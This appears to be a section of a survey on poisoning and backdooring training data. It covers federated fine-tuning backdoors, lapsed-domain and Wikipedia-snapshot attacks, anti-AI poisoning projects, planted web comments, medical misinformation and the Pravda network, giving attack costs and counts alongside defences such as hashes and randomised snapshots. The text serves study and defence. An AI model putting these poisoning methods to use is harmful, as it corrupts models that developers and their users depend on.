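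Detectors varied just as much. When Dao and colleagues gave MultiKrum the exact number of malicious updates in each round, about 83% of the updates it rejected were malicious, and the fixed trigger's success rate fell to 12.2%. FLAME caught 11.5% of the malicious updates, and 96% of the updates it rejected were honest.

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why single defences fail. Detectors and size limits work against updates that are far from the honest ones, while brief extra training on clean data removes the weak backdoors that come from updates close to the honest ones. An attacker who knows which defence the server uses can send the kind of update it misses. In the paper's tests, the attacker also saw every honest update before sending its own. One malicious client in 20 then achieved a success rate of 90.5% against a size limit, 97.3% against Krum and 87.5%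 against clean training. The most resistant detector tested failed with four malicious clients.

If the server uses both kinds of defence, a malicious update has to be close enough to the honest ones to pass the detector but strong enough to survive the training on clean data. Three such combinations withstood every attack that Fenaux and colleagues tried. In the main setting, the server needed 2,000 clean images, slightly fewer than one client held. A developer may have that many public photographs, but clean examples of what people type in private are harder to obtain. The attacker also controlled one client in 20, a far larger share than is likely among phones, so the results are more relevant to small groups of organisations.

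### Federated fine-tuning of language models

Organisations can also use federated learning to adapt an existing language model. *FedGraph* (2026), which proposes a defence, still describes the effect of backdoors in this setting as underexplored. In the experiments so far, a poisoned source of text can matter more than a malicious client.

In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) assumed that every client was honest but that some had unknowingly collected poisoned text. Ten clients trained two models of about seven billion parameters, Vicuna and Llama 2, to answer questions. They trained only a small set of parameters added to each model. One of the triggers was the ordinary word "Firstly". When poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data and were spread over all the clients, the backdoor's success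 rate was between 93% and nearly 100%.

The backdoor's success depended heavily on how the poisoned text was distributed among clients. When 10% of the data held by one of the ten clients was poisoned, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time. With four such clients, it worked more than 60% of the time. When all ten clients had 2% poisoned data, it worked more than 70% of the time. If the clients hold equal amounts of data, that is 2% of the total, compared with 4% when four clients have it, so half as much poisoned text had a comparable effect when it was spread across all the clients.

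Zhao and colleagues explain this by noting that each affected client's update contains a small change towards the same backdoor, and these changes add up in the average. Krum and a detector called FreqFed kept the success rate near zero while fewer than half of the clients were affected, but failed once most were. If every client has used the same poisoned source, Krum has no clean update to select.

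Malicious clients can also weaken a language model's general safety. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) found that a federated version of Llama 3.1 8B produced noticeably more harmful content when 20% of clients were malicious. The malicious clients' updates looked clearly different from honest ones, so a server could filter them out if it could see the updates.

### What a server can check when it sees only the sum

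Most of these defences have to inspect individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose three clients have updates of 4, 6 and 11. The first and second share the number 50, the first and third share 20, and the second and third share 70. They send 4 + 50 + 20 = 74, 6 − 50 + 70 = 26 and 11 − 20 − 70 = −79. The server adds these up and gets 21, the correct total, but can infer nothing else about the individual updates if the random numbers come from a large enough range. If the third update were 1,011, the server would get a suspicious total of 1,021 but could not identify the client responsible.

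Updates can reveal what people typed, so a developer cannot simply switch off the protection that hides them. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, for this reason, real systems did not use detectors. The developer can still test the combined model, but does not know which trigger to test for. The server can also train the model on clean data, though in tests by Fenaux and colleagues a single client could defeat that defence when the server used no other.

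A client can, however, prove that its hidden update is within a size limit. The tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Armadillo* (2025) uses the fact that every whole number from zero upwards is the sum of four squares. To prove that a hidden whole number *x* is no larger than a limit *B*, the client finds four whole numbers for which

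*B*² = *x*² + *a*₁² + *a*₂² + *a*₃² + *a*₄²

and proves that the equation holds without revealing *x* or the four numbers. If *B* is 10 and *x* is 7, the squares must add up to 51, and 49 + 1 + 1 + 0 does. If *x* is 11, they would have to add up to −21, which is impossible. For a whole update, the client replaces *x*² with the sum of the squares of all its parameters. The cryptography uses arithmetic that starts again from zero after a very large number, so the client must also prove that its numbers are too small to wrap around.

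Such proofs can greatly increase the amount of data clients send. In *RoFL* (2021), a client with an update of 262,000 parameters had to send 75 megabytes, 72 times as much as without protection. If the data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the ten-million-parameter Reddit model from 2018 would require almost three gigabytes per client per round. Checking only a random sample of parameters against a limit on each reduces the work. If at least 0.5% of the parameters in a harmful update exceed the limit, as *RoFL* assumes, a sample of about 3,700 would miss all of them only once in a hundred million times. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) also accepts a small chance of error to reduce the work of the proof, and its sum includes only updates from clients that pass.

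A client can prove more than the size of its update. In *zPROBE* (2022), the server puts clients into random groups, learns only each group's average and takes the median of those averages. Each client then proves that its update is close enough to that median. This restores some of the protection of a robust aggregation rule, but an honest client with unusual data may fail the test, and an attacker can still make small changes within the permitted distance.

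According to *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), clients can prove that they carried out a training step correctly, though developers have to keep the statements being proved simple because phones have limited computing power. A phone could then no longer fabricate an update, just as it cannot in Google's newer system. An attacker would have to rely on false data, and in the 2018 word-prediction test that approach needed about 250 times as many participants for a similar effect. But the clients studied by Zhao and colleagues would pass these checks, because they trained correctly on text that someone else had poisoned.

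## Image lists and encyclopedia snapshots: who controls the sources

Developers who train on web data usually start from a collection that someone else put together, and assume that its contents are still what the collector saw. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two ways that assumption fails. An attacker can take over a web address after a dataset's maintainer has listed it, or change a page just before the maintainer copies it. Both attacks work even if the maintainer and nearly all of the sources are honest.

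### Lists of addresses that outlive their owners

Many of the largest public image datasets list the web addresses of images instead of storing the images themselves. LAION-400M, for example, contains 408 million addresses, each with a caption taken from the page where the image appeared. Storing the images would be expensive and could raise copyright or privacy problems, so each developer downloads them from the original sites, sometimes years after the list was made. The captions are fixed, but whoever controls a site on the day of the download decides which image the developer gets. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer see different things at the same address.

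An attacker can take over images in a dataset without breaking into the sites that host them, because anyone can register a domain name once its owner stops paying for it. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues checked every domain in ten datasets to see which had lapsed. They also estimated how many images an attacker could take over by spending $1,000 on the cheapest lapsed domains.

| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On lapsed domains | Available for $1,000, at least |
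|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |
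| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1.3 billion | 0.37% | 0.02% |

Older lists tend to have more lapsed domains, but new ones have some too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released, someone could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or some 41,000 images, for about $60 a year. At $10 a year per domain, that would buy six of the 5.6 million domains on the list. Six could be enough because some lapsed domains hold thousands of images each. The millions of honest site owners offer little protection when an attacker can choose which sites to buy.

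Buying a domain affects only developers who download the list afterwards. To see whether anyone was still downloading the lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. CC-3M, by then four years old, still had at least 29 a month.

They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack, and found none. In CC-3M, one domain had changed hands and now returned different images, but the new owner was only showing an advertisement. They found no such case in LAION-400M, where they could inspect only a sample of the many changed sites.

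### How many images an attacker needs

Carlini and colleagues chose 0.01% as their yardstick because of an earlier experiment in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021), which attacked models like OpenAI's CLIP that learn from captioned images. Such a model turns each image and each caption into a list of numbers. Training moves an image's numbers towards those of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a new picture, the model compares its numbers with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest phrase.

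An attacker who wants a particular picture classified as a basketball can add copies of it to the dataset with captions about basketball. The captions have to vary, because with a single caption the model might adjust the caption's embedding (the numbers that represent it) instead of the picture's. A backdoor attack works similarly, but uses many different pictures that all carry the same small patch.

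In the 2021 experiments, the attacker supplied the images and wrote their captions. Someone who buys a lapsed domain can change only the images, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether the attack still worked without control of the captions. On their own copy of LAION-400M, they picked ten pictures and a wrong label for each. For each picture, they found 1,000 listed images whose captions already contained the label and replaced them all with the picture. They did the same with ten harmless pictures and captions marked as unsafe, to cause errors in a filter for explicit images. The domains needed for each test would have cost at most $1,000 in total.

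| Attacker's aim | Images in the dataset | Poisoned images | Poisoned share | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One picture gets a wrong label (2021) | 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| One picture gets a wrong label (2021) | 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% |
| Any picture with the patch gets a wrong label (2021) | 3 million | 300 | 0.01% | 50% |
| One picture gets a wrong label, captions fixed (2023) | 408 million | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 60% |
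| A harmless picture is flagged as explicit (2023) | 408 million | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 90% |

An attacker could buy 41,000 images for $60, about forty times as many as the attack on a single picture used. A real attack would probably cost more, partly because the cheapest images may not have the captions an attacker needs.

Carlini and Terzis also tested whether adding clean images weakens a backdoor. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was equally strong in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million images, even though the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned images, it was just as strong in datasets of up to a million, but weaker at two and three million. This suggests that an attacker needs a minimum number of images, above which adding clean data makes little difference. To limit the number of models they had to train, they measured how similar the model's embeddings of patched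 images were, rather than how often the attack succeeded.

The attacks on a single picture fit less well with the idea that an attacker needs a fixed number of images, whatever the dataset's size. In the larger dataset, the attacker used five times as many images and succeeded half as often. Carlini and Terzis trained only 32 models for each test, so some of that difference may be chance. They also did not test a backdoor on a dataset of hundreds of millions of images. Even if a backdoor still required 0.01% of the images at that scale, an attacker could afford it.

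Model size also mattered. A model with one million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with five million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did. According to *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), researchers have since designed more effective triggers and extended the attack to federated training and to other kinds of data.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

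Wikipedia doesn't allow developers to crawl its live site for training data, so they use the complete copies, called snapshots or dumps, that it regularly publishes. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words that trained BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, and 1.5% of the Pile, a later and more varied collection.

Anyone can edit most articles, and volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. But a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when the copying program reached it, even if an editor removes it soon afterwards. The program starts at a known time and goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an outsider can predict roughly when it will reach a given article and make an edit just before then. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

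The researchers made no edits themselves, and estimated the risk from the public record of past edits and snapshots. They could predict when the program would copy an article to within about an hour, and roughly 32% of reversions took longer than that. For a more cautious estimate, they counted an edit as captured only if it was present for the entire period in which the program could have copied the article. They found that 6.5% of malicious edits would have got into the snapshot under this rule.

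This is the basis for the claim that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. The figure is a share of articles, not words, and reaching it would require editing every article, which Carlini and colleagues expect edit limits and account bans to prevent. In a smaller attack, the estimate implies that a snapshot would capture about 65 of every 1,000 well-timed edits. In a language model, 250 documents have been enough to create a backdoor. An attacker would need about 3,800 edits to get that many altered articles into one snapshot. That many bad edits within a day would probably attract attention, although the attacker could repeat an edit after an editor removed it.

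Wikipedias in other languages were often easier targets. Of 35 that Carlini and colleagues examined, 22 had a higher estimate than English, and the highest was 25.3%. Smaller encyclopedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. Models for these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, because less other text is available.

### Content hashes

A maintainer can protect a list of images by publishing a hash of each one, which is a short code computed from the file. Changing even one pixel produces a different hash. After downloading an image, the developer recomputes its hash and discards the image if the two hashes differ. With a secure hash function such as SHA-256, nobody can practically construct a different image that has the same hash.

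Six of the ten datasets adopted this after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three larger LAION lists. Carlini and colleagues also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

Publishing hashes helps only if developers check them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but of the six most popular download programs for each, only one checked them. A hash also shows only that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash, so an image that an attacker replaced before then will still pass the check.

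The main drawback of checking hashes is that it also rejects images with harmless changes. A site may compress its pictures again, crop them or replace them with sharper versions, and any of these changes the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A developer who required matching hashes would therefore discard 1.8 million images. An attacker with $1,000 could have replaced about 2,600 images, so nearly all of those discarded would be harmless. This is why the maintainers of LAION-400M made the check optional.

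A perceptual hash, like the one included in COYO-700M, stays the same when an image changes only slightly, so it would keep more of the data. But attackers can alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so the hash gives little protection against an attack.

Conference reviewers objected that the attack in Carlini and colleagues' paper works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked these checks. Even after they published the attack, three new image lists, MMC4, OBELISC and Falcon RefinedWeb, came out without hashes.

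### Randomised and delayed snapshots

Wikipedia could make its snapshots harder to predict by copying articles in random order. Editors take about 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. If Wikipedia spread the copying randomly over 24 hours, the snapshot would capture an edit that lasted 2.5 hours only about one time in ten.

Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections trusted editors made in the meantime. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day instead of five minutes would leave a fifth as many in the snapshot. Neither method catches subtle errors that editors overlook, and both work less well for articles that few people watch. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report any change to its snapshots.

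Neither repair suits Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages that many language models learn from. Its pages have no trusted original version to compare with, and no body of editors corrects them. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting an image and caption only if they appear together on many different sites. That would restore something like an honest majority, but it would discard anything that appears only once. An attacker could get around the rule by buying more sites or by posting the same material on other people's pages, as *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes for text.

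### Image lists since 2024

Newer lists have the same weakness. DataComp, a project for comparing image datasets, publishes lists of image addresses and software for downloading the images. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) found that 98.3 million of the 128 million images in one of these lists were still available, and warned that anyone downloading them is exposed to poisoning. In a larger download that ran until April 2026, *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) retrieved 76.1% of the images. Only 39.6% were usable, though that figure also reflects the project's minimum size requirement.

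A missing image is not necessarily open to attack, because its owner may have deleted it and kept the domain. But these losses show how quickly the content at the listed links can change from what the list's maintainer saw. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) argues that LAION's two-billion-image list has so many dead links that targeted attacks are fairly easy.

*Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset whose maintainers avoid the problem by storing the images themselves, which they can do because the images are in the public domain. If they have to remove an image, they replace it with a similar one from about 25 million others. The developer then depends on one group of maintainers instead of thousands of site owners, but such a collection can include only a small part of what is on the web.

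### Activists who poison their own sites

Some site owners now feed corrupted material to AI companies on purpose. After the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, artists on the portfolio site ArtStation uploaded pictures reading "NoAI", partly to spoil future training data. More recent projects target text and code.

The best known, Poison Fountain, began in January 2026. It supplies a practically endless stream of faulty text and code, which site owners can place where crawlers will collect it. Its website calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and declares, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", Futurism reported. According to Red Hot Cyber, an anonymous organiser told The Register, a technology news site, that five people run the project and that some of them work for large American AI companies. The organisers were encouraged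 by research in which Anthropic planted backdoors with a small number of documents.

Other people have built tools around Poison Fountain. Miasma, a program for website owners, sends crawlers its text along with links that lead to more of it. Miasma's makers present the program as a way to fight back against companies that take people's work. Discourse Poison Fountain, an unaffiliated add-on for online forums, tells crawlers by default to avoid the poisoned pages, so only crawlers that ignore such instructions should collect them. Two older programs, Nepenthes and Iocaine, trap crawlers in endless mazes of generated pages, mainly to waste their time.

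Crawlers readily collect invented pages. The IETF's *Feeding the Crawlers* describes an experiment in which a site full of them answered more than 600 million requests from bots. The requests alone do not show that any of the text reached a training dataset.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched actual datasets for this material and found 564 documents in Common Crawl from three sources that people had disclosed on Reddit. They also found one Nepenthes page in FineWeb, a filtered dataset for training language models. The true numbers may be higher, because the search covered only known sources. But the movement looks small. Among 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, they found 151 about poisoning training data, not counting posts about tools that alter images.

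They also tested whether ordinary filters would remove the material. In Poison Fountain's code, 66.5% of samples contained invented facts, misused software functions or broken logic. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public set of filters for code, compared with 95.0% of real code. The filters check a document's form, not its correctness. Only 16.4% of the text from the crawler traps passed the filters for ordinary text, but a small change in punctuation raised that to 91.9%.

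TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that commercial models are hard to poison because companies clean and review their data, and that specialised systems for hospitals or banks are at greater risk. The companies' own filters may well be stricter than the public ones that Zhang and colleagues tested, but their results suggest that a company would have to check whether code works, not just whether it looks normal.

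In a laboratory experiment cited by Zhang and colleagues, fewer than 100 images altered with Nightshade, a tool that researchers built for artists, corrupted how a version of Stable Diffusion responded to a particular prompt. Later work found that simple processing, such as enlarging the images, weakens the protection such alterations provide.

Nobody appears to have measured any effect of the text projects on a trained model. The 564 documents in Common Crawl outnumber the 250 that were enough for a backdoor, but those 250 all trained the model to give the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's errors have no common trigger, and correct code elsewhere in the data contradicts many of them. A Reddit group briefly got a false report of the US president's death into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), but a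 search summary can repeat a page that the search has just found without any change to the model.

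## False claims posted across the web

Expired domains and encyclopedia edits give an attacker access to a few well-known sources, but most of the text that trains a language model comes from ordinary web pages, many of which let strangers post comments. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues asked whether someone could get a false claim into a model's training data by posting it in thousands of comment sections. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that planted text survives every step from the web page to the finished dataset.

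### From a comment section to the training data

Common Crawl saves web pages, and the developer then extracts the readable text and filters out pages that look like junk. HalfLife treats these steps as a chain of probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filters)

To estimate the first probability, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a 2025 crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They posted nothing on real sites. Instead, they replaced the comments in the saved pages with planted questions and answers, 37.5 words long on average, and ran a standard program for extracting text, which kept 71.9% of them. Finally, they applied the filters behind Dolma 3, an openly published training dataset. Rules about length, repetition and blocked addresses kept 28.8% of the pages, a language check kept 40.4% of those because the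 rest were not in English, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained. Together, the filters kept 5.5%, so the result is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The backdoors in Anthropic's experiments needed only 250 documents. To get that many planted comments into the finished dataset, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013). Most of those pages have no comment section, so an attacker who skips them needs to post only about 6,300 comments (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)), which an automated program can easily do.

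The true number is probably higher. Some sites block automated posting in ways that a saved page does not reveal, and only about 23% of the pages with comments accept them from people without an account. An attacker who posted only on those would have to try about 820,000 random pages to get 250 successes, but would still post only 6,300 comments. The calculation also assumes that Common Crawl visits the page after the attacker has posted. Large AI companies use their own crawlers and filters, which may let through more or less than Dolma 3's.

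A planted comment's content hardly affects whether it gets through the filters. The filters score a whole page, and a comment of a few dozen words changes little of it. One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. They also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival.

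Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, about half of 0.13%. The 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before filtering, and filtering removes most pages, so the poisoned share of the finished dataset would be even larger. But to poison that much, an attacker would have to post on every page with a comment section, about 68 million pages in a monthly crawl of two billion. One attacker is unlikely to do that, so the comparison only shows how much of the data is exposed to strangers.

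Developers could strip comments before extracting the text, or compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments with suspicion. Site owners could require accounts or limit how fast anyone can post. Such changes could spread quickly because 85% of the pages with comments use WordPress.

### Why advertisements do not work

Buying advertisements is unlikely to put false claims into Common Crawl, even though anyone can pay to appear on thousands of sites at once. Advertising networks fill their spaces only when a visitor's browser runs a script, and Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts. Among more than a million advertising spaces on 330,567 saved pages, Graf and colleagues found that 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement.

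They then loaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run scripts. Most of the advertisements now appeared, but about three quarters of the ad spaces held separate frames, whose contents are not part of the page's text. Only 5.6% of the spaces contained readable text, and advertisers had written none of it. The text was topic suggestions from Google and stray code.

### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether this also removes poison. They planted four kinds of text in pages that had already passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

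| Planted text | What they looked for afterwards | Pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repeated instruction | The repetition | 1.0% |
| A trigger with an answer to a harmful request | The trigger | 6.7% |
| The same text | The harmful answer | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

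Rewriting is a good defence against backdoors that rely on strange strings of characters. To end up with 250 pages of random characters, an attacker would now have to try about 16 million pages instead of 190,000. For false claims, the number rises only to about 290,000, because a paraphrase is supposed to preserve the meaning of a text, including any false claims in it.

### What planted claims do to a model

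The figure of 250 documents may not apply to ordinary claims, which honest authors can contradict. So Graf and colleagues also trained models on claims about three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the first company. They used 40 for training and kept 20 for testing.

The researchers trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens of Dolma 3 web text per parameter. Poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. To test each model, they compared the probability it gave to an answer favouring the attacker's company with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models gave the answer favouring the attacker's company a higher probability 52% to 55% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison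 added to that rate.

| Parameters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1%, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the lowest rate, the poison affected larger models more, probably in part because they trained on more text, so the same share amounted to more poison. The model with 709 million parameters trained on about 284,000 poisoned tokens at a rate of 0.001%, and its preference shifted by 11.1 points. The smallest model trained on about 260,000 at a rate of 0.01%, and its preference shifted by 9.5 points. With ten times as much poison in each, the shifts were 17.6 and 18.6 points. The number of poisoned tokens therefore predicts the shift much better than their share does,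 even though these claims have no secret trigger. This may not hold for claims that honest pages often contradict. Far more pages discuss whether vaccines are safe than compare the comfort of a Citroën with that of a Renault.

Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to answer requests, removed much of the effect. The tuning data was ordinary chat and safety examples with no poison. At the 0.1% poisoning rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%. After tuning, the largest model's shift was between 2.3 and 3.3 points at all three rates, which is only one or two of the 60 test answers. The first three columns come from poison written as a dialogue with user and assistant labels. Poison without those labels, which is harder for a filter to spot, shifted the largest model by 18.2 points before tuning and had no measurable effect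 afterwards.

These results are reassuring about a planted preference for one company over another, but the models were tiny by current standards. Nobody has shown that the decline continues in models hundreds of times larger. The test also measured the probabilities of fixed sentences, which may not predict what a model writes in answer to an open question.

### Medical misinformation

A medical experiment found harm at the lowest of these rates. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025), researchers planted false medical articles in the Pile. They used AI to generate 150,000 of them within 24 hours, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. A model trained on this data produced 4.8% more harmful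 content.

Benchmark scores did not reveal the damage. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, notes that the poisoned models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. NYU Langone, the hospital system where some of the researchers work, reports the same for the benchmarks that developers use to evaluate medical models.

The researchers put the articles directly into the dataset, so the articles did not have to get past a crawler or a filter. They were about 500 tokens each, far longer than the comments in Graf and colleagues' study. If a 37.5-word comment is about 50 tokens, a million tokens is 20,000 comments, and an attacker would have to post roughly half a million comments to get 20,000 into the data. An attacker who published whole articles on their own sites would need fewer pages, but each article would have to pass the filters without being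 part of a respectable page.

As a defence, the researchers compared the model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. This check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, though about a fifth of the answers it flagged were harmless. It protects users but doesn't repair the model, and it requires an agreed body of facts to check against, which politics lacks.

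### The Pravda network

Propagandists already publish on this scale. The Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites, has used AI tools to put out millions of articles. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi compiled a list of 306 of its domains. According to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, the network almost certainly aims to influence the answers of language models, and its English site gives crawlers a directory that makes its pages easy to copy.

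In November 2024, Common Crawl held 37 pages from that site. A year later it held about 40,000, which is 0.002% of a typical monthly crawl. If they passed Dolma 3's rules and quality check as often as the pages that Graf and colleagues tested, about 5,400 would remain, more than twice the number of false articles in the medical experiment. But they cover many subjects instead of one, and a developer can remove them all by blocking the domain.

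A page may be in Common Crawl without having influenced a model. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, by giving it the opening of an article and checking whether it continued word for word. The model reproduced almost all of an article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. It reproduced none of the text DFRLab tried from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have learned from them without memorising the wording.

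A Chinese operation called Glassbridge mostly failed, as advertisements did, because its pages load their text with a script and Common Crawl saved them without that text. Press releases on the same sites did not depend on scripts, and Llama reproduced one of them almost verbatim.

The test could not show whether any model had learned from Pravda, because Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles. DFRLab nevertheless concludes that outsiders have already compromised training data, and that only full retraining can undo the damage. Its evidence supports the claim of compromise for RT and some press releases, but not yet for Pravda. The claim about retraining also seems too strong, because ordinary instruction tuning removed much of a planted preference in Graf and colleagues' larger models.

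### How often chatbots repeat the claims

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions, had chosen obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that identified it as disinformation.

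In April 2025, they ran their own audit, putting 13 questions to each of four chatbots, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. A Pravda site appeared as a source in 34 (8%), but only four used it to support the claim. About a third of the others presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives readers little warning.

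Audits from 2026 disagree even more widely, largely because they asked about different things:

- *Kremlin narratives and the war in general.* Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, generated questions automatically from propaganda and from news about Ukraine. They put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers, as they explain in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026). Fewer than 10% agreed with the propaganda, even when the question was about a narrative that the Kremlin was promoting. The rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.
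- *Claims from one Russian organisation.* The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a group under EU sanctions. About one in six supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).
- *Subjects with little mainstream coverage.* GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examined 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. They repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% and 71% of cases.

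The last figure includes contested claims as well as false ones, and GDI deliberately looked for subjects on which a chatbot would find little besides such claims. It therefore measures the worst case, and the figure from Greene and Shapiro is closer to what most users would see. Results also depend on the product. Huo (2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that when NPR and NewsGuard tested false stories from Russia, China and Iran, chatbots mostly debunked them, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

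### Training or live search

Most current chatbots can search the web while they answer, so a false claim may come from a search result instead of from training. Alyukov and colleagues argue that Pravda appeared in their audit because of what they call data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 answers that cited Pravda were responses to narrow questions closely matching its stories, and none were responses to the three questions about widely debunked claims. They argue that if the network had successfully influenced the models, it should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

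Links to Pravda pages are good evidence about search, since they suggest that the chatbot had just found those pages. They are weaker evidence about training, because a model can repeat something it learned without linking to anything. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, 17 did not rely on a Pravda link. Gemini gave about two thirds of the 21, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Gemini's errors might have come from its training data, from other websites, or from a tendency to agree with the question. The audit also came early, since Common Crawl had hardly any of the network's English pages until late 2024, and the models of April 2025 could not have learned much from them there.

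A data void can itself result from manipulation, because someone can invent a story that no newspaper has a reason to cover and then be the only source on it. GDI describes this as a deliberate tactic, and Demos found that propagandists place false material on respectable-looking sites so that chatbots will find it in a search.

The best evidence that propaganda can work through training comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), who showed that state-controlled media in training data influence how models discuss politics. They concentrated on China, as Hendrix (2026) notes in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*. In one experiment, described in *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, they gave Llama 2 additional training on state-scripted articles, other state-controlled news or ordinary web text, and compared its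 answers with the original model's. Newer models complete memorized phrases from state media more often than the older models in the study did.

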